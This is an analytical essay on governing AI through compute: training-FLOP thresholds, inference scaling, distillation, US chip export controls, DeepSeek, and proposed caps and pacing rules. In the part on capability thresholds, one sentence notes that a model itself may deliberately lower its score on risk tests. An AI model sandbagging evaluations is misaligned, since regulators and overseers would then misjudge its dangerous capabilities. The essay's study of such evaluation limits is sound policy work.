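Hooker paraphrases Sutton's bitter lesson as the claim that "throwing more compute at a problem" has consistently beaten attempts to use human knowledge. She agrees that scaling has produced persuasive gains, but thinks it is also popular because a bigger model is a less risky proposal than a new technique and fits into a company's quarterly planning. She writes that the lesson cannot explain why Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, does worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion.

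The example is less damaging than it looks, because parameter count is not the same as training compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama-3 8B. Falcon therefore has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much training compute. The example also doesn't contradict Sutton, who never claimed that the biggest model of a given year would be the best. It does count against the proxy claim, because a regulator who ranked the two models by training FLOP would still put Falcon above Llama-3 8B, the better model.

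Her broader evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Over about two years, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent. She credits better data and techniques such as instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good responses. These improvements add little or nothing to the FLOP count.

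Hooker also doubts that anyone can say at what scale risk begins. To choose a threshold, a legislator needs to predict which abilities will appear at that scale, but scaling laws have proved reliable mostly for a model's error at predicting text. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. The best-documented harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, also grow with scale, but they appear in models far below either threshold.

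The American threshold for biological models shows how a compute threshold can fail. By the time Hooker wrote, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times the threshold amount of compute without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, would then apply.

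In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker widened the argument from regulation to research. She expects future progress to come from synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, better interfaces between people and AI, and more computation when a model is in use. She also argues that the belief in scaling has pushed universities to the margins and led companies to stop publishing. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach says Hooker is either early or about to be very publicly wrong, because her essay came out as the largest data-centre operators were committing another $500 billion to hardware.

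Events since then don't settle whether Hooker is right. OpenAI's largest training run produced GPT-6 Astra, so larger runs still bring gains. One of her three replacements for scaling is also a way of using compute, so Sutton's lesson implies that it would work. Hooker makes a strong case against using training compute as a measure, but a much weaker one against the claim that computation causes progress.

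### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim, whose earlier work linked Sutton to compute governance, and Leonie Koessler accept much of this. They say that training compute correlates with a model's error, error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend using it only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. In their view, the safety measures required of the developer should then depend on tests of the model.

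Their reasons are mostly administrative. A developer can easily calculate training compute, and can estimate it before training begins. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. They put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, and one of 10^25 at about $7 million. Other fields use similar filters. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a number that is easy to check but doesn't directly measure harm.

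The argument for using compute to measure risk has less support. Heim and Koessler cite Sutton's essay among their sources for the correlations known as scaling laws, although it contains none. They cite it again, next to two empirical studies, for the claim that a model's architecture and training algorithm affect its capabilities much less than training compute does, but Sutton measured neither effect. Experiments that Gundlach and colleagues published a year later suggest that the two effects aren't independent, since the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM seems to grow with compute.

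Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer can't easily evade a compute threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention. That distinction matters for prosecuting a developer, but a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP poses the same risk whether or not its developer was trying to evade the threshold.

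Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but defended thresholds because the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler likewise expected that improvements after pre-training would not let a model skip whole generations of scaling. Both claims were reasonable in 2024, but a year later OpenAI released GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than its weaker predecessor.

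That reversal matters less when compute is used to filter models than when it is used to rank them, since GPT-5 may well have been above 10^25 FLOP anyway. A filter fails only when a model that deserves attention falls below the threshold. Some critics of compute thresholds accept them as filters. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the executive order "a plausible first draft" on the grounds that its real purpose was to make four leading companies talk to the government. It objects to using compute thresholds for rules that impose real costs on developers.

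### Moving compute from training to use

Reasoning models create a more direct route under the line. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from research on the trade-off between training and use, which suggests that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, turns this into a rule of thumb:

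effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute on a problem, the rule adds 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude to its effective training compute. The model then performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That is above every threshold in the table, but the training compute counted under the law would still be 10^24 FLOP.

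Whether anyone can afford 10,000 times as much inference per answer depends on how many questions the model has to answer. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. The increase would bring each answer to 10^7 tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that is 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the training compute. Ten billion such answers would take more than 3,000 times as much compute as training. A company could not run a mass-market service this way, but someone who needs one very good answer could pay for it, and one answer may be enough to do serious harm.

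Ord notes limits to the rule. Extra inference helps most with long, methodical tasks and with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques also reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, so running the original GPT-4 for 100,000 times as long would not have kept improving its results. But developers have been raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, and Ord thought that a research tool built on o3 might already exceed what 10^26 FLOP of pre-training alone would produce.

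Inference scaling also helps regulators in one way. If a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of inference compute, anyone who steals or downloads the weights must pay for that compute, so the weights are worth less to them. This slows the spread of a dangerous capability, but it doesn't make the threshold any better at identifying that capability.

Counting inference compute as well would not easily fix the problem. A training threshold applies to the model itself, and the developer can know whether the model exceeds it. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each user runs the model, which may change from one question to the next. Ord suggests a compromise that covers every model above 10^26 FLOP, as well as smaller models, perhaps above 10^24, trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this is more complicated and has fewer clear cutoffs.

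Others would regulate inference separately. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that recent writing on governance is converging on the view that training thresholds remain useful for screening but aren't enough on their own. It sorts proposals for governing models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each mechanism is to working. It also criticizes the lack of coordination between engineers, who have designed mechanisms that fit no legal framework, and policy writers, who have proposed duties without a way to implement them.

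### What counts as training?

Even training compute has become harder to define. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent more compute and developers repeat it many times for the same model. The AI Act's recital counts any activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These broader definitions have held up better, because reinforcement learning now takes a substantial share of some developers' training compute.

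Distillation shows how much the definition can matter. Suppose a teacher model with 10^12 parameters writes 5 × 10^12 tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a student model with 10^10 parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 3 per cent of the European threshold. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12, or 10^25 FLOP. The student is therefore just over the threshold if a regulator counts the compute used to generate the text, as the recital proposes, and far below it otherwise. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher, although much of the student's ability comes from that training.

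Hooker lists further cases that existing laws left open in 2024. Several models may work in sequence, or as agents that use tools and consult one another, and the system may be more capable than any of its parts. A developer may also download another company's model and continue training it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, so a developer may change a model substantially with very little new compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats measuring the compute used by complex architectures as an unsolved problem and calls for standard methods. It also considers how an authority could detect an undeclared training run.

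Some training methods may hide progress for a while. Ord describes a loop in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, without search. If a company improved a language model this way internally, the compute would count towards the European threshold. But Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the company deploys the model in the EU, so outsiders might not know how capable the best systems had become.

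### How a model falls below the line

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold even if nobody changes how they count. Suppose a developer finished training a model in January 2026 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, another developer can match the model with 2 × 10^26 / g^t FLOP after t years. The model could be matched below 10^26 after log 2 / log g years, and below 10^25 after log 20 / log g years. With three of the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier, the dates are:

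| Efficiency gain per year | Matched below 10^26 FLOP | Matched below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | December 2026 | January 2030 |
| 3× | August 2026 | September 2028 |
| 10× | April 2026 | April 2027 |

California's law would cover the first model, but on any of these estimates, a second developer could within a year train an equally capable model that the law wouldn't cover. The calculation assumes that the second developer knows the new methods and that they work as well at the smaller scale, which Gundlach's results give some reason to doubt. It also leaves out distillation and longer reasoning, which would make the dates earlier.

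Heim and Koessler suggested setting the compute threshold about ten times lower than seems necessary, as a buffer against future improvements made after pre-training. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, that progress alone would use up a tenfold buffer in about two years.

The cost of using a given capability is falling faster still. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 after one year and $6 after two. The pace varies greatly between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

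These figures describe the price of running models, which also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so a regulator can't use them to work out how fast a training threshold should fall. They do show that a capability soon reaches many more people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Many such models are probably below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach it, nearly four times as many as Meta used for Llama-3 8B.

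### Other ways to draw the line

If a regulator lowered the threshold each year to keep pace with algorithms, it would soon cover start-ups and university groups, because cheaper chips and better methods also let more developers reach any given threshold. At the 1.5-fold annual improvement in what a dollar buys, the $7 million run that crossed the European threshold in 2024 costs about $3 million two years later. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this gives reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. It should generally fall if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger, unless society's defences improve as well, and rise if the aim is to watch the most advanced models. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the frontier, which suggests the second aim. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a threshold set at the frontier is a tenth of the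 frontier 17 months later.

Hooker proposes a dynamic threshold. Each year, a regulator would examine the 5 to 10 per cent of models that scored highest on an index combining compute with tests for the risks the government cares about. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 per cent of the median, so the line moves with incomes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends dynamic thresholds, as well as clearer rules for counting FLOP. A percentile keeps the regulator's workload steady, but the number of models examined doesn't depend on how many are dangerous. If a third of the models could help an amateur make a weapon, most of that third would go unexamined.

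Thresholds based on capability come closest to what the laws are meant to control. But developers can test a model's capabilities only once it exists, when someone may already have stolen it. The tests can also miss a dangerous ability, and the developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the score. Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, but advised regulators against using it for now. Regulators would have to choose a performance test to measure it, and the result would be no better a guide to risk than that test.

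The remaining proposals set thresholds based on money or on the developer. New York's original $100 million test would have excluded cheap training runs, so a model could have fallen outside the law as computation got cheaper. Under California's revenue test, a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a frontier model without facing the law's heaviest duties. But a rule aimed at the developer doesn't depend on assigning every FLOP to one model, and it could cover a company's internal systems and experiments as well as the models it sells. It would still miss a small company that matched last year's frontier on a modest budget. To cover that company, a regulator needs a way to identify capable models that were cheap to train, such as the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP after an alert from its scientific panel.

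## Can control of chips still control AI development?

A rule that makes developers report large training runs is still useful if it misses a small one. Export controls and caps on training have less room for error, because governments use them to keep someone from building a model at all. They depend on the bottleneck claim, that nobody can reach the frontier of AI without very large amounts of compute, and on governments keeping that compute away from whoever they want to stop. Either condition can fail on its own, so a country under export controls might catch up without the restricted chips or by getting them despite the controls.

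### What the American rules say about compute

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chip-making equipment. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS justified the rule by saying that such hardware improves data processing and analysis, including through AI, and that China was rapidly building supercomputers with military uses. This reasoning would hold even if compute were only one of several useful inputs to AI.

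BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. It changed the performance limits that determine which chips need a licence and extended the licensing requirement to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, wherever in the world they wanted the chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

The bottleneck claim is easier to find in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule would have capped the number of AI chips that companies could send to most countries, exempting a group of allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one aim as giving trustworthy buyers access to the best American models and to the large clusters of chips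 "necessary to train them". Calling the clusters necessary amounts to making the bottleneck claim, though only as background.

The same rule also controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS evidently recognized that anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training, so chips are a bottleneck only for people who can't get a finished model.

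In May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule and that officials should not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

In between, BIS loosened one of the older controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Among other conditions, total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of the number shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's computing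 capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That is a much weaker aim than keeping China away from the frontier. If effective compute grows at the measured rate of 10.7× a year, a country with half as much compute is only about three and a half months behind.

### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply restricted chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in any country. But a Chinese company could rent time on someone else's chips. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

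A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this gap. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. It says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "AI". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a higher risk of diversion.

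The new control applies when a data centre provides a Chinese-headquartered customer with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Together, these perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, or about 3 × 10^17 at 40 per cent utilisation. A customer just under the limit would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

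The limit is therefore well suited to stopping frontier training runs but less suited to restricting inference. Morrison Foerster says it applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as a unified whole. Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, but a company can divide the work of answering users' questions among separate sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their models abroad.

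### Efficiency gains for leaders and followers

Even a control that nobody evaded would have to cope with falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an example: training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They modelled what such improvements do for developers with different budgets, using the formula

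p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer invests in training compute, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let developers, including those already ahead, get higher performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

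Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each training run, a smaller company spends $10 million and an individual spends $10,000. Improvements in chips and algorithms together multiply the training a dollar buys by 4.5 every year, the combined rate used earlier. A dangerous capability, X, requires training that would cost $3 billion in year 0. The table converts each budget into the amount that would have bought the same training in year 0.

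| Year | Leader | Smaller company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 1 | $4.5 billion (has X) | $45 million | $45,000 |
| 4 | $410 billion | $4.1 billion (has X) | $4.1 million |
| 9 | $757 trillion | $7.6 trillion | $7.6 billion (has X) |

The leader gets X within a year, the company within four and the individual within nine. But the leader always has 100 times as much effective compute as the company, which reaches each level about three years after the leader. Efficiency gains spread every capability to more developers but don't change the order in which they get it.

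Pilz and colleagues then relaxed their assumptions. In practice, leaders keep increasing their budgets and keep some methods secret, and both widen the gap. If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year while the company's stays at $10 million, the company needs about five and a half years to match what the leader can do in year 3. A performance ceiling narrows the gap, because followers catch up once extra performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that bigger budgets brought almost no improvement.

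In this model, an export control reduces how much compute a follower can buy with a given budget but doesn't stop the access effect, so it only delays X. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the delay to build defences, but warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker. Sastry and colleagues later also suggested using the delay to build defences.

The paper presenting this model explicitly assumes that compute is a main determinant of capabilities, and adds that a large training run also requires talented engineers. It lists ways for a follower to get a capability from the original developer's AI model instead of training its own: using the model through the developer's online service, downloading published weights, or stealing them. The paper considers online access the safest of these because the developer can monitor and restrict it. The later dispute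 over Chinese models is largely about whether that is true.

### DeepSeek as a test

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. The company built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $6 million, according to DeepSeek. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 per cent.

Many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Some argued that DeepSeek had shown that frontier AI does not take much compute, which would refute the claim that compute is a bottleneck. Others argued that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Hwang had given a similar warning in 2018, that restricting hardware might encourage people to find ways around it.

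Amodei rejected both versions in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in the answer, but most of his argument is arithmetic that readers can check. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, at a cost of "a few $10M's", and he judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about a factor of two worse. At that rate, a model that is twofold worse and trained a year later should cost an eighth as much, or just under $4 million if Sonnet cost $30 million. But DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, about 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. With that shorter gap, the expected cost is about $5 million to $7 million, so DeepSeek's $6 million is roughly on the existing trend.

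He also distinguished the cost of one training run from the company's total spending. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, which he guessed was a third to a half of what the main American companies had. DeepSeek used the chips for the experiments that made the $6 million run possible. Denain and Wu later measured the same gap between final runs and total research compute at other companies.

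Amodei was less impressed by R1 than by V3. R1 added reinforcement learning to an existing model, and in early 2025 every company was spending so little on this stage that an increase from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models, but Amodei expected this to end quickly as leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the same stage.

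Finally, he argued that cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, because companies put the savings into better models. This performance effect is his best answer to the claim that efficiency makes controls pointless. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He saw the controls as a way to keep China from getting millions of chips, not the tens of thousands that DeepSeek had.

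At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute grows 10.7× a year, so a company with a half to a third of the leaders' chips should trail them by roughly 3.5 to 5.5 months. Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, so DeepSeek was somewhat further behind than its reported chips would predict. If it had made compute unimportant, one would expect it to be less far behind than predicted.

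But R1 isn't good evidence that the controls worked, either. By Amodei's account, much of DeepSeek's stock consisted of H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and H20 chips, which were still legal. Because DeepSeek could buy much of its hardware legally, R1 doesn't show what happens to a developer without it. R1 did show that a new method can shrink a leader's advantage, because everyone can get the first large gains with little compute. In Sutton's account of AI history, new methods repeatedly displace old ones, so followers may get this chance again.

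DeepSeek-V3 also shows how much a modest amount of compute can now do. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. A Chinese company renting just under the limit in the November 2026 rule could repeat that training run in a little over four months.

### The gap in late 2026

In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest publicly available American models, and further behind the models that American laboratories had built but not released. The gap had not widened to years, although Amodei had expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters.

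A six-month gap corresponds to about a 3.3-fold difference in effective compute at the measured rate of growth. If Chinese developers had only a tenth of the leaders' compute and no other help, they should have been about a year behind. So either they had more compute than the controls were meant to allow, or they made up the difference another way, and there is some evidence for each.

SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Sastry and colleagues put the power use of 20,000 H100s at just over 25 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million. The number may be lower because newer chips draw more power each, but they also do more work. Amodei had written that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle, and that even $10 billion of trade was hard to hide. Johnson cites reports that the Chinese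 company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

If these figures are roughly right, far more chips got past the controls than Amodei thought possible. Enforcement would have failed, but that wouldn't count against the claim that chips are a bottleneck, because Chinese companies would have caught up by getting the chips. Chips spread among many owners are also less useful for training than the same number in one cluster, so even 1.2 million might not have put any one developer level with OpenAI.

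### How much of the catching up is distillation?

The other explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

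Reuters reported in November that people close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. American officials have a motive to blame copying rather than their own export controls, and Chinese developers have a motive to credit their engineers.

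Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer buys 10 billion tokens of worked solutions from a leading model at $10 per million tokens, for a total of $100,000. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^10, or 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A cluster at the November limit could do it in under six hours. But the developer still needs a strong model to start from, and pre-training that model takes the compute that the controls are meant to withhold. Distillation therefore weakens the compute bottleneck most in the later stages of training, which have become much more important since 2024.

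How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation matters for policy. A developer that learned only by copying American models would stay behind them, and would fall further back if American companies blocked its accounts. In that case, restricting access to models would protect the lead better than restricting chips. If Chinese developers owe more to their own methods and to smuggled or rented hardware, blocking accounts would change little, and they could eventually overtake. The gap of some months is compatible with both explanations. A better test is whether the gap widens after American companies cut off large-scale copying, or whether it is larger on tasks where a model's outputs reveal little about how it reached them.

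Distillation also weakens a policy based on keeping the lead, because the more widely American companies sell their best models, the more examples their rivals can collect. A company can prevent this by withholding a model from sale, but it then loses the revenue that pays for its next cluster.

### A ceiling that has to fall

Export controls restrict one country and leave everyone else free to scale up. Some people want to limit training everywhere because they expect advanced AI to be catastrophic no matter who builds it. Yudkowsky called for this in a March 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and limit how much compute anyone could use to train a model, with no exception for governments or armies. The limit would be lowered over the years to make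 up for more efficient algorithms.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and let it be monitored. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

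Both proposals acknowledge that a fixed limit on compute would not be enough. The table shows how far a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to stop the best permitted model from improving, and how long 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take to reach the ceiling. It compares the measured 3× annual gain in algorithmic efficiency with a 1.2× gain, a figure chosen arbitrarily to represent a research ban that mostly works.

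| Years after the treaty | Ceiling if algorithms gain 3× a year | Time on 16 H100s | Ceiling if algorithms gain 1.2× a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 1 week | 4 × 10^23 | 2 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 45 minutes | 1.6 × 10^23 | 10 months |

At the start, the limit on undeclared clusters fits the limit on training very well, because secretly reaching the training ceiling with 16 chips would take about five years. After ten years of threefold yearly gains, the ceiling would be so low that a single gaming card running at 4 × 10^13 FLOP a second could reach it in five days, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. The research ban is essential to the MIRI proposal because slowing research keeps the problem confined to data centres for much longer.

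In the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed, the ban on algorithmic research is the hardest part to enforce. Sastry and colleagues gave algorithms low ratings for how easily governments can detect or withhold them, and gave chips high ratings. A treaty that depends on suppressing ideas therefore loses much of the advantage of governing compute. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty could work if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that advances in AI or in training methods could make it less effective.

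A cap on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective, because researchers who could run fewer large experiments would probably find fewer improvements. But they would also put all their effort into small models, where progress has been fast when people have worked on it, as in training models to match GPT-2. Existing models are also a problem because they can help with research, and a cap on training would not remove them.

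The two policies therefore need different versions of the bottleneck claim. An export control succeeds if the restricted country stays behind while the frontier moves. A global cap stops the frontier, which removes the performance effect and leaves only the access effect, so every gain in efficiency brings more people closer to the forbidden level. For a cap to work, the claim has to hold for a fixed capability over decades, and this version has the weakest evidence.

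### Do the 2026 pacing proposals use compute?

The proposals that attracted the most attention in 2026 were less drastic. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. They wanted to slow a kind of activity that training FLOP measure poorly, as the acceleration at Anthropic showed.

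Amodei set out more specific legislation in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier laboratories would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators on site. The government could block a risky training run. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His measures depend on judgements about risk, capability and waiting periods rather than a cap on compute.

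Compute still matters to both proposals, but it is secondary. An official who can block a training run has to know that it is about to start, and a large data centre is much easier to notice than a decision inside a company. An international agreement would need a way to check that countries were complying, and counting chips is one of the few available. Neither use requires training compute to be a good measure of what a model can do.

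The waiting period also uses up part of a leader's advantage. At the measured rate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days. A developer with three times its rivals' effective compute could stay ahead if it alone had to wait once, but it would lose its lead if it had to wait twice in a year. American companies could accept the rule more easily if export controls kept Chinese developers well behind, or if China agreed to wait as well. The more AI itself speeds up research, the more of the lead each day of waiting uses up, and the shorter the wait that a fixed advantage in chips can cover.
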